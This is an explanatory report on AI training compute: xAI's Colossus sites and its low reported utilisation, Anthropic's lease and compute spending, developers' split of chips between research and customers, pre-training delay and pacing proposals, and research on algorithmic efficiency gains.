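xAI also started Colossus 2 in an existing building, a Memphis warehouse that it bought in March 2025. By 22 August, Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, counted 119 chillers there, enough to provide about 200 MW of cooling for roughly 110,000 GB200s. xAI had needed six months to get this far, compared with 15 months for a project by Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI. Once again xAI avoided waiting for the grid. It bought a former power plant just across the border in Mississippi, where regulators let it run gas turbines for up to 12 months without a permit.

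The chips took a little longer than the cooling. Epoch AI estimates that the first 110,000 were online by October 2025, seven months after xAI bought the warehouse. SpaceX's filing gives 91 days for the first cluster at Colossus 2, so the company probably started counting later, or stopped when only some of the chips were running. Such differences make claims about building speed hard to compare.

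A large grid connection can arrive long after the first chips. On 29 November 2026, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said a new high-voltage link would give Colossus 2 almost 1 GW more power. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) notes that the utility has not confirmed the amount or a date. The last approval on record was for more than 100 MW.

### Networking and fault testing

Chips that train a model together exchange data constantly, so the network has to grow with the number of chips. At Colossus 1, every GPU has its own 400-gigabit connection, and three layers of switches link the servers. According to the Russian news report *В крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска* (Jin, 2026), SpaceX can add chips to Colossus 2 in blocks of 110,000, and optical links and network equipment have become the main limit.

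Even chips in the same building may not work as one computer. The first 100,000 chips at Colossus 1 are in four halls of 25,000, and Lockwood mentions rumours that xAI didn't design the halls to run as a single system. But in February 2025, xAI reported running jobs on more than 150,000 GPUs. If a single job used that many, the rumours were wrong or out of date.

Engineers then run the chips under heavy load to find the ones that fail early, along with bad cables and switches. Developers rarely publish how long this takes. CoreWeave's figures include this testing because they cover the time until the hardware starts earning money. At Colossus 1, any testing of the first racks had to fit into the 19 days before training began.

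Renting a working data centre avoids nearly all of these steps. When Anthropic announced in May 2026 that it would use all of Colossus 1, it expected to have more than 220,000 GPUs within the month.

### The training run and the release

Four numbers determine how much arithmetic a training run performs:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × MFU × time

MFU, or model FLOP utilisation, is the share of peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training. If 100,000 H100s run for 90 days, or 7.78 million seconds, at 40% MFU, they perform:

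100,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 × (7.78 × 10^6) ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

At 11% MFU, the same run takes 90 × 40/11, or about 327 days. To finish in 90 days, the developer would need about 364,000 chips.

More chips shorten a run, but not quite in proportion. While training Llama 3, Meta measured an MFU of 43% on 8,192 H100s and 41% on 16,384. Doubling the chips therefore made training about 1.9 times as fast.

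After pre-training, the developer still has to do post-training, test the model and prepare to release it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, then spent seven months on further work and testing before releasing it in March 2023. xAI was quicker with Grok-3, which it released in February 2025, five months after the first 100,000 chips came online at Colossus 1, where it trained the model. The whole process, from starting work on the old factory that became Colossus 1 to releasing the model, took ten months.

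Colossus 2 has taken longer to produce its first major model. According to SpaceX's May 2026 filing, quoted in Willison (2026), the company was still training Grok 5 there. That was 14 months after xAI bought the warehouse and seven months after the first chips came online.

Because of these delays, a new model reflects the compute its developer had some months earlier. If a developer's compute grows fourfold a year, it has twice as much at release as it had six months before. Comparing developers' latest models with their current chips can therefore be misleading.

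### Why chips fall short of their peak speed

A developer can work out its MFU during a run from the number of tokens it processes per second:

MFU = (6 × parameters × tokens per second) ÷ (number of chips × peak speed)

For a model with 400 billion parameters on 16,384 H100s, 2.7 million tokens per second corresponds to 40%.

Two MFU figures may not be comparable. An H100's peak in 8-bit arithmetic is twice its 16-bit peak, so a run that reaches 40% of the 16-bit peak reaches only 20% of the 8-bit one. MFU measured on a single run while it is going well will also usually be higher than an average over all of a developer's chips, including idle ones.

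Chips lose some computing time waiting for data from one another. In a typical large training run, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes different text. At the end of each training step, the groups combine the changes they have calculated for the model's parameters. Within a group, the chips split the model among themselves and pass intermediate results to one another. Good software sends data while the chips are still calculating, but they have to wait whenever the transfer takes longer than the calculation.

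**Memory** limits utilisation when it is too small or too slow. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, while training commonly needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 6.5 terabytes for Llama 3's 405 billion. The parameters and related data alone would fill more than 80 H100s, and spreading them over many chips adds communication. Training also needs room for the intermediate results of the forward pass. If there isn't enough, the software discards some of them and calculates them again during the backward pass. This keeps the chips busy, but MFU doesn't count the repeated arithmetic as useful. The processor can also sit idle because the memory doesn't supply data fast enough.

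Slow chips hold up fast ones because every chip has to finish its part of a training step before the next step can begin. One overheating chip can delay thousands of others. When a cluster mixes chip generations, the older chips delay the newer ones if each chip gets an equal share of the work.

**Hardware failures** interrupt the whole run because the chips depend on one another. Over 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, Meta logged 419 unexpected stops, about one every three hours, and traced roughly 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. After each stop, the software had to restart from the last saved copy of the model and repeat any work done since. Meta still trained for more than 90% of the time, so the average stop took up at most 19 minutes.

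Training runs are interrupted more often as clusters grow. If 100,000 chips failed at the same rate per chip, a run would stop every 30 minutes. Losing 19 minutes each time would waste more than 60% of the run. Failure rates on newer hardware may differ, but a developer with a cluster six times as large has to recover much faster or keep training while it replaces the faulty part.

**Idle time between experiments** lowers average utilization across all of a developer's chips. The Information describes chip use in model development as "bursty". Researchers start many jobs at once, then need time to study the results and decide what to do next. Inference is steadier because customers send requests all day.

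**Immature software** is a particular problem on new chips. Each generation has its own memory layout, number formats and connections, and programmers have to rewrite the code for the most heavily used calculations to suit them. Until they do, a new chip may be only slightly faster than the old one in practice, and its MFU is lower because its peak speed has risen more than its actual speed.

**Moving between makes of chip** requires more rewriting. Nvidia, Google and Amazon each supply their own software for turning a program into instructions for their chips, and code that runs well on one can run slowly or not at all on another. Engineers also have to check that small differences in how the chips do arithmetic don't spoil a long training run. Anthropic does this work for Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainiums, so it can use capacity from many suppliers. It already had software for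 Nvidia chips when Colossus 1 became available.

### The 11% figure at xAI

In April 2026, Michael Nicolls, the SpaceX executive who had taken charge of xAI, told staff in a memo that the company was "clearly behind" its competitors and that the training performance of its compute was "embarrassingly low", according to Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO*. The company planned to improve training performance significantly within two months.

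xAI had around 500,000 Nvidia GPUs, and a person who had seen data in an internal memo told The Information that the company's model FLOPs utilization (MFU) had been about 11% in recent weeks. A researcher at a rival firm called that appallingly low, though he said most of xAI's competitors found it hard to exceed 40%. Wccftech's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* puts Meta and Google at 43–46%.

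The number of chips is plausible. Epoch AI estimates about 230,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 and 220,000 at Colossus 2 by April, and xAI probably rented tens of thousands more. The MFU figure comes from anonymous sources, but Nicolls's reported criticism supports it.

If the figures are comparable, xAI lost a great deal of compute. At 11% utilization, 500,000 chips do as much useful arithmetic as about 138,000 of the same chips at 40%. Fixing its software could have helped xAI as much as buying more than a million extra chips. Its rivals differ much less from one another, since a developer at 46% gets only 15% more from each chip than one at 40%.

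Many reports misread the figure as the share of chips in use. Wccftech wrote that xAI could use only 11% of its GPUs, or about 60,000. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* first describes the figure correctly, as a share of theoretical computing power, but then discusses the cost of unused GPUs.

With an MFU of 11%, the share of xAI's chips that stood idle could have been anywhere from zero to 72.5%. Busy chips also run below their peak speed, and even the best-run developers have an MFU below 50%. All of xAI's chips could have been busy at 11% of peak speed, or 27.5% of them could have been running at 40% while the rest did nothing.

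### What could explain it

Uneven research use probably accounts for some of the gap. If the 11% is an average over all of xAI's chips and the 40% describes single runs at other companies, the comparison is unfair to xAI. Chips serving Grok's users would also lower the average, because writing an answer one token at a time depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic. But idle time could explain the whole difference only if nearly three-quarters of xAI's chips were idle, and other developers also run experiments and serve customers. Nicolls also complained specifically about training performance, which suggests that the training jobs themselves were slow.

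Tom's Hardware emphasizes that Colossus 1 uses a mixture of chips. It cites analysts at Mirae Asset Securities, a South Korean investment bank, who count roughly 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s. In a training run across all of them, the GB200s would finish early and wait for the older chips. Tom's Hardware calls this effect "exponential" at this scale.

Simple arithmetic suggests that mixing chip types can't by itself explain an MFU of 11%, because so few of the site's chips are fast. H100s and H200s have the same peak speed, and a GB200 is about 2.5 times as fast, so the whole site could match 250,000 H100s. If every chip ran at the speed of an H100, the site would match only 220,000, a loss of 12%. That would reduce an MFU of 40% to about 35%. Different memory sizes and software needs could reduce it further.

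Colossus 2 is another reason to doubt this explanation. It uses only Blackwell chips, and its first phase alone had as much peak speed as all of Colossus 1. If Colossus 1 had contributed nothing and that first phase had reached 40%, the average over both would have been 20%. The actual average of 11% means the newer chips also performed badly or were often idle.

In a third account, Ludlow (2026) reported for Bloomberg in *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It* that xAI had planned to train its best models using three sites together. Colossus 1 is more than 10 miles from the other two, and people familiar with the matter said that communication delays between the sites and an ageing network hindered this plan. SpaceX didn't respond to Bloomberg's request for comment.

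Distance alone is unlikely to be the cause. Light crosses 10 miles of optical fibre in less than a tenth of a millisecond, while a training step in a large run typically takes seconds. The capacity of the links and how the software divides the work matter more. Ontiveros and colleagues describe Google as a master of training across several data centres, so it can evidently be done. The network problem may well explain why xAI gave up combining Colossus 1 with its newer sites, but it can't explain low utilisation in jobs that ran within one site.

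Weak software fits the evidence best. It would affect both old and new chips, and a company could hope to improve it in two months, too short to replace hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Musk had said in March that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that the company was rebuilding it. Business Insider also reports that eight of the engineers who founded xAI with Musk had left since January, including people who had led technical teams. Nicolls put new people in charge of pre-training, training tools and compute infrastructure.

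This is an inference, because xAI hasn't published a breakdown of its losses. It may also have hoped to raise its average within two months by moving training to Colossus 2. Most likely, poor software caused the largest part of the loss, and uneven use and mixed hardware made it worse.

### The lease of Colossus 1

Anthropic announced the lease on 6 May 2026, about a month after the memo. It gets roughly 325,000 GPUs, including its part of Colossus 2, according to Fortune (2026). At $15 billion a year, that comes to about $5.30 per GPU per hour. Google's later agreement with SpaceX, at $920 million a month, comes to about $11.50. Google's GPUs are probably all Blackwells, while most of Anthropic's are older.

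The contract runs until May 2029, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice, according to the filing that Willison quotes. Ludlow reports that Musk wants to be able to take the chips back if compute becomes very scarce. Anthropic therefore can't rely on this capacity as much as it could on its own data centre.

Musk wrote that leasing Colossus 1 was acceptable because the company had already moved training to Colossus 2, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. But sources told Bloomberg's Ludlow that SpaceX leased the site because it had trouble using it and decided it would be worth more to other companies. Both accounts can be true, since problems at Colossus 1 would have been a good reason to move training elsewhere.

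The same weaknesses matter less to Anthropic, which said the new capacity would directly help its paying subscribers. A copy of a finished model needs only a small group of chips, and copies don't have to wait for one another, so Anthropic can run one on H100s and another on GB200s. If a chip fails, only the copy that uses it stops. Colossus 1 could therefore be worth more to Anthropic for inference than to xAI for training.

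## How developers divide chips between research, training and customers

Anthropic rented Colossus 1 largely to serve its paying subscribers. Chips serving customers aren't available to train the next model, so the compute a developer can put into getting ahead depends on how it divides its chips as well as how many it has.

### What the chips do

Besides experiments and final training runs, developers use chips to train some models they never release and to generate training data. In reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, a model repeatedly attempts a task, such as fixing a faulty program. Software or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Much of the compute goes into producing the attempts, which is technically inference, although its purpose is to train a model.

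Developers also run finished models for their own staff. Engineers use AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks, to write code and run experiments. This is also inference, and it helps make the next model.

The rest of the inference is for customers, including running the smaller models that check conversations for misuse. Some customer conversations later become training data, so this use can also contribute a little to research. At any given moment, some chips are idle because they are spares, under repair or newly delivered.

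These overlaps make it hard to say what counts as research. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that developers log the chip-hours each job uses, sort the jobs by whether they make AI more capable, and let an independent auditor check the result. They admit there would be many edge cases. For now, outsiders have to rely on company accounts, in which each developer decides for itself what counts as research.

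### Why the total can mislead

Suppose one developer has 1 million H100-equivalents and uses 60% of them for research and training, while a rival has 1.5 million and uses 35%. The first developer has 600,000 for making its next model. The rival has only 525,000, despite having 50% more chips overall, and would have to raise its share to 40% to match the first.

The chips that serve a developer's customers today aren't available for the model its researchers are working on now. But those customers' payments buy compute for later models, so a developer with more customers isn't necessarily worse off.

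### OpenAI's spending in 2024

OpenAI showed investors a breakdown of its costs in September 2024, and journalists later reported the figures. It expected to spend $3 billion that year on compute for training and $1.8 billion on inference. It also counted $1 billion for research compute, which was that year's share of a cost it was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumes the period was two years, so that OpenAI used $2 billion worth of research compute in 2024. OpenAI hasn't explained how it separates training from research, so Epoch AI combines them into $5 billion for research and development (R&D), or 74% of the compute total.

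Epoch AI then estimated how much of the $5 billion went into the final training runs of models that OpenAI released. The largest was GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks its run used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. With values near the middle of these ranges, the cost is:

60,000 chips × 120 days × 24 hours × $2 ≈ $350 million

OpenAI's final training runs together cost roughly $500 million, about a tenth of its R&D compute spending and 7% of its total compute bill. About two-thirds of the bill went to experiments, data generation and unreleased models, and about a quarter went to serving customers.

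The figures are approximate because OpenAI was still projecting its spending for the last quarter. They also leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

A year later, the size of the final training run had become an even worse guide to the effort behind a model. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once it learned to scale up post-training.

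### Final runs at smaller developers

Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared it with the estimated cost of training the models they had released:

| Developer | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
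|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Final runs took less than a quarter of the money at all three companies. The evidence is mixed on whether followers need fewer experiments because they can learn from the leaders what works. MiniMax fits this idea, but Z.ai doesn't, and MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Denain and Wu don't draw a firm conclusion from three companies.

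Final runs probably make up a larger share of the arithmetic than of the spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often. If final runs take 10% of the spending and reach 40% MFU, while everything else averages 20%, they do 18% of the useful arithmetic:

(0.10 × 0.40) ÷ (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.20) ≈ 0.18

Taking chips away from experiments to double the compute in the final training run would, by the scaling law, reduce the loss by only about 3%. An experiment that finds a way to halve the compute a model needs would give the same improvement, and the developer could use the method again in later runs.

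### Anthropic's filing

On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must publish before selling shares on an American stock exchange. Its compute and infrastructure expenses were $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that most of the compute bill was for R&D and less than a third was for serving customers.

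In dollars, that means at least $4.5 billion for R&D and less than $3 billion for customers in six months. The R&D figure is nearly as much as OpenAI spent on R&D in all of 2024. The split is surprisingly close to OpenAI's that year, given how much Anthropic's sales had grown.

These are shares of spending, and the shares of chips could be different. Anthropic pays much more for some chips than for others. If the expensive chips it rented in a hurry are mostly used to serve customers, then serving customers takes up a smaller share of its chips than of its spending.

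Even so, the filing helps in comparing Anthropic with OpenAI. By Epoch AI's estimates, Anthropic had 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and OpenAI had 1.74 million. If Anthropic gave 60% to R&D, it used about 710,000 for R&D. If OpenAI still gave 74%, as in 2024, it used 1.29 million, more than Anthropic's entire stock. But if serving hundreds of millions of users had reduced OpenAI's R&D share to 40%, it used about 700,000, roughly the same as Anthropic. Estimates of total compute aren't enough to determine which share is closer to the truth.

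### Rationing in 2026

When demand exceeded computing capacity in the first half of 2026, developers had to decide who would get less of it. Anthropic restricted heavy users of Claude through usage limits.

Anthropic could have served these people by moving chips from research. If customers were getting a third of its compute, moving another tenth of the total to them would have raised their capacity by 30%. R&D had more than half of the total, so its compute would have fallen by less than a fifth. Anthropic may have moved some chips this way, but most of its compute spending over the six months still went to R&D.

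This choice was expensive. Anthropic's revenue in those months was more than five times what it spent on compute for customers, so additional capacity could have been very profitable. Anthropic lost less by limiting subscribers, who pay a fixed monthly price, because it loses money only if a subscriber who reaches a limit cancels or would have bought more. Customers who pay per token bring in more revenue whenever they use more, so a developer has a reason to restrict subscribers first.

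OpenAI closed Sora, its video generator, whose users had been competing for chips with ChatGPT's users and OpenAI's researchers. Epoch AI estimates that training Sora Turbo, a 2024 version, took 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. The top of that range is higher than for GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main language models. Closing such a product frees both the chips that serve it and those that would have trained its successor.

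A developer that doesn't want to choose between customers and research can rent more chips at short notice, but at a higher price. In the third quarter, Anthropic earned $1.72 of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute and infrastructure, down from $2.08 in the second, according to the research firm Sacra. Anthropic attributed most of the fall in its profit margin to $5 billion of more expensive short-term compute. The SpaceX lease, at $3.75 billion a quarter, probably accounts for much of that sum.

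### Moving chips from one use to another

Little public evidence shows how quickly developers move chips between uses, but it can technically be fast. If a server is in a suitable data centre and the software already works on it, engineers mainly have to stop one job and load a model. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, enough for a model with 400 billion parameters, which takes up 400 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. Loading it at 10 gigabytes per second takes 40 seconds. Redirecting customers' requests and checking that everything works will take longer, but probably hours rather than weeks.

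Chips that serve customers are harder to move to a large training run than to smaller jobs. A large run needs tens of thousands of chips on one fast network at the same time, while the chips that serve customers may be spread over many sites. Small experiments and reinforcement learning attempts can use a few servers at a time, so a developer could run them at night, for example, when fewer customers are online.

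Contracts can make it much slower to move chips from one use to another. If SpaceX's own researchers needed the chips at Colossus 1, the company would have to give Anthropic three months' notice. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Claude on chips for their cloud customers, and Anthropic can't simply take those chips for an experiment. Anthropic may also have promised large customers a certain capacity.

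How a developer can use its chips also depends on their type and location. If its training software is ready only for TPUs, it can't use freed GPUs for its next training run. Chips that are older or far from the main site may still be good enough to serve customers but hard to include in a large training run, as xAI found with Colossus 1.

Some of these limits may ease for Anthropic. It plans to set up its own data centres, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), and could design them for the mix of work it wants. It would still depend on the chips it has already ordered.

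### Anthropic's pretraining delay

In November 2026, Anthropic delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, but continued to use its chips for other work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay arguing that AI companies need to slow down enough to manage the risks. The delay was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended) and the security that protects its parameters from theft. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026).

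The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, expects a much smaller effect on AI's abilities. Its model gives a median delay of only 2 to 3 days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

The main reason is that R&D continues while a pre-training run is delayed. Larsen and Dean, who belong to the same group, list the inputs to AI development as training compute, compute for experiments, and the work of people and AI systems. The delay holds back only training compute. Researchers can still test methods, generate data and improve existing models, using some of the chips set aside for the run. When the run starts in January, it can include whatever they have learned.

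A rough calculation, separate from the group's model, gives a similar-sized result. If final runs take about a tenth of R&D compute, as at OpenAI in 2024, leaving that tenth unused for 42 days wastes as much compute as stopping all R&D for about 4 days. Using the chips for experiments instead would reduce the loss.

The group expects much more from measures that interfere with research itself. Amodei has proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model to improve later ones, and Anthropic will try a 14-day wait as an experiment. Larsen and Dean propose limiting the share of compute that developers may use to make AI more capable. The group's median or rough estimates are:

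| Measure | Expected delay |
|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pre-training | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| A 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research |
| A 60–90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research |
| A 15% limit on compute for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year until AI research by AI sets off very rapid progress |

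The rows use different milestones, so they aren't exactly comparable, but the differences between them are large. The pre-training delay happens once, whereas a waiting period applies repeatedly and stops a developer from using its best model to build the next one. The limit on research compute has the largest effect because it permanently removes chips from experiments, data generation and internal agents as well as from training.

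Even waiting periods have a limited effect in this model. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the model themselves in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They found that a 14-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, by 37 days. They attribute the limited effect to research continuing with the previous AI system.

All these numbers depend on assumptions that nobody can test yet. The estimates for waiting periods are medians of very wide ranges, and they assume that the rule applies to every small improvement in a model, an assumption Lifland calls generous. Lifland also thinks 2 to 3 days is slightly too low for the pre-training delay.

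OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, recently published a graph of pre-training loss over time, in which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, see a remarkable acceleration over the past year or so. If pre-training is now improving models unusually fast, postponing it should slow a developer's progress more than before. But Pachocki acknowledges that a limit on pre-training wouldn't cover advances made outside pre-training, which is also why the delay holds back so little of Anthropic's research.

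Amodei's "very substantial" is compatible with Lifland's 2 to 3 days because Amodei was comparing Anthropic with its competitors, while Lifland's figure is about when AI becomes dangerous. At its recent pace, the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 1.6 points in six weeks, twice Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in September. Anthropic could therefore lose the lead for a time if its next release comes six weeks late.

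Anthropic may be able to make up part of the delay with more chips. If its compute grows fourfold a year, it will have 17% more in January than it had six weeks earlier. A run that would have taken 90 days could then take about 77, and the model would be ready 29 days late instead of 42. At the recent rate of progress, a 29-day delay is still equivalent to 1.1 points.

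## How far better algorithms can replace chips

A developer short of chips can also get ahead with better algorithms. Estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from about 1.6-fold to 20-fold a year. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what researchers count as an algorithm and in the size of the models they test.

### Constant and growing gains

The usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose the old method reaches some result with compute C, and the new one reaches the same result with:

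C ÷ f(C)

Then f(C) is the new method's gain at that scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* writes it as a function of C because the gain may differ between small and large models.

An algorithm with a constant gain of 2 halves the compute needed at every scale. A model that took 10^21 FLOP takes 5 × 10^20, and one that took 10^25 takes 5 × 10^24. Another algorithm's gain might grow with scale, from 2 for the small model to 20 for the large one, which would then need only 5 × 10^23 FLOP. A developer that tests both algorithms only on the small model will think they are equally good.

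### The 22,000-fold estimate

The best-known figure for past progress comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 for which they knew the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the loss on standard collections of English text. They then fitted a scaling law in which each passing year acts like extra parameters and extra data:

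loss = A ÷ (effective parameters)^α + B ÷ (effective data)^β

Effective parameters and effective data are the actual amounts, each multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with time. Ho and colleagues estimated the speed of progress from the growth rates that best fit the 231 models. They tried about 90 versions of the equation and checked each on models they had left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

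Extending this trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a gain of about 22,000-fold, though later work usually cites that figure for 2012 to 2023. Physical compute grew about a millionfold from 2014 to 2023, so it contributed more than algorithms did. Ho and colleagues call the 22,000-fold figure a naive extrapolation. They did not directly observe even a 10,000-fold gain, and their method can't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training text.

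In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho later described another weakness of the equation. It treats all developers as having equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that true progress might be up to nine times slower.

### Looking for the sources of the gain

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, first published in November 2025, Hans Gundlach of MIT and colleagues tried to trace the 22,000 to particular inventions. They began with ablations, in which they replaced one part of a small modern model with 3.6 million parameters with an older version and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

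Most parts mattered little. The largest gain, 1.87-fold, came from moving the step that rescales the network's intermediate values. A better optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters during training) gave a 1.67-fold gain, and a newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44-fold. Different schedules for the size of the adjustments changed the result by less than 5%.

The gains also overlapped. Multiplied together, the separate gains imply that the modern model should be 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM, the leading type of language model before 2017. When Gundlach and colleagues compared the two models directly, the modern one was only 7.9 times as efficient. They attribute this to how well the parts of a modern model suit one another, which means an old part does more harm in a new model than in the model it came from.

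They then included published estimates for three things they hadn't tested: mixtures of experts (about 2-fold), better training data (about 3-fold) and better software for splitting text into tokens (about 1.6-fold). The combined gain was about 76-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

### Two changes that grow with scale

Most of the missing gain could come from changes that help large models more than small ones. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, processes all the tokens of a passage at once during training, which suits chips that do thousands of operations in parallel.

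Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of sizes, transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. After subtracting the part of the loss that no model can remove, they found:

LSTM: loss ∝ C^(−0.067)

transformer: loss ∝ C^(−0.093)

Setting the two losses equal shows how the transformer's gain depends on the LSTM's compute:

f(C) ∝ C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ C^0.28

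Each time the LSTM's compute grows tenfold, the transformer's gain over it nearly doubles. On the fitted curves, the gain is 7.9-fold at the loss used in the ablations and 29-fold at a lower loss. Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives a 352-fold gain for an early transformer. Improvements after 2017 hardly changed the exponent, so their gain stayed roughly constant as compute grew.

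The other large change was a better way to divide compute between parameters and data. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers in 2020 to put most additional compute into larger models. In 2022, Google DeepMind's work on a model named Chinchilla found that parameters and data should grow about equally. With 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the formulas that Gundlach and colleagues use give these two models:

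| Rule | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan (2020) | 50 billion | 43 billion |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 5.8 billion | 370 billion |

Changing to the Chinchilla rule is worth 3.7-fold at this scale and more in larger runs.

The two changes together give a gain of about 1,309-fold, out of a reconstructed total of 3,360-fold. Because gains multiply, researchers compare their logarithms, and by that measure the two changes account for 88% of the total (log(1,309) ÷ log(3,360)). Ho's figure of 22,000-fold is about 6.5 times the reconstructed total, and the difference could come from better data, inventions nobody tested or errors in the extrapolation.

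If this is right, much of the apparent steady progress in algorithms came from growth in compute. A developer that trained the same transformer design at a larger scale every year would appear to improve its algorithms by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM. Developers that stayed at 10^16 FLOP would have gained only about 20-fold from algorithms, less than chips improved in a decade.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

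The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 figures lie about five orders of magnitude beyond the data, and small errors in the exponents change them greatly. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain would range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, although the two scale-dependent changes would still account for most of it. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning large transformers than large LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might scale better than this one did.

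Kaplan's rule is itself a warning. It was wrong partly because the experiments behind it used models that were too small.

Other evidence suggests that scale matters even more than Gundlach and colleagues estimate. They treat mixtures of experts as a constant 2-fold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites one study that found a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP. The studies disagree about the size of the gain, but in both it was still rising with compute. Some other methods help less as compute grows. For example, strict filtering of training data helps small models, but there is evidence that the benefit disappears with enough compute.

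### Tests at two sizes

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed dividing methods into those that need large compute and those that help at any scale. It put the transformer and mixtures of experts in the first group, and estimated from published results that the transformer gave a 20- to 50-fold gain and mixtures of experts a 7- to 11-fold gain. Rotary position encoding (the newer way of encoding word order) and layer normalisation (an early form of the rescaling step) each gave a gain of about 1.7-fold and helped small models too.

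They then trained models of two sizes. Two of the methods change attention, the step in which a transformer relates tokens to one another. Sparse attention relates each token to only some of the earlier ones, and multi-query attention stores less information about each. A gain below 1 means the method made training less efficient:

| Method | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
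|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The attention methods hurt the smaller model substantially and the larger one hardly at all. This fits the idea that they need scale, but neither method helped at either size. The methods that were supposed to help at any scale lost much of their benefit when the model only doubled in size. The experiment used two model sizes and a fixed number of training steps, so it can't show where either trend ends, but it does show that a gain measured on a small model can be a poor guide to the gain on one twice its size.

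Josephson (2025), one of the researchers, guesses in the summary *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that methods needing large compute account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain. This is a rougher estimate than Gundlach's 88%, and the two aren't comparable because only Gundlach's is a share of logarithms.

### Better data and distillation

Much of what people call algorithmic progress may be progress in choosing training text. Patel and Han tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) by combining seven published model recipes with seven public datasets, one of each per year from 2019 to 2025. They trained the combinations from scratch with up to 10^19 FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

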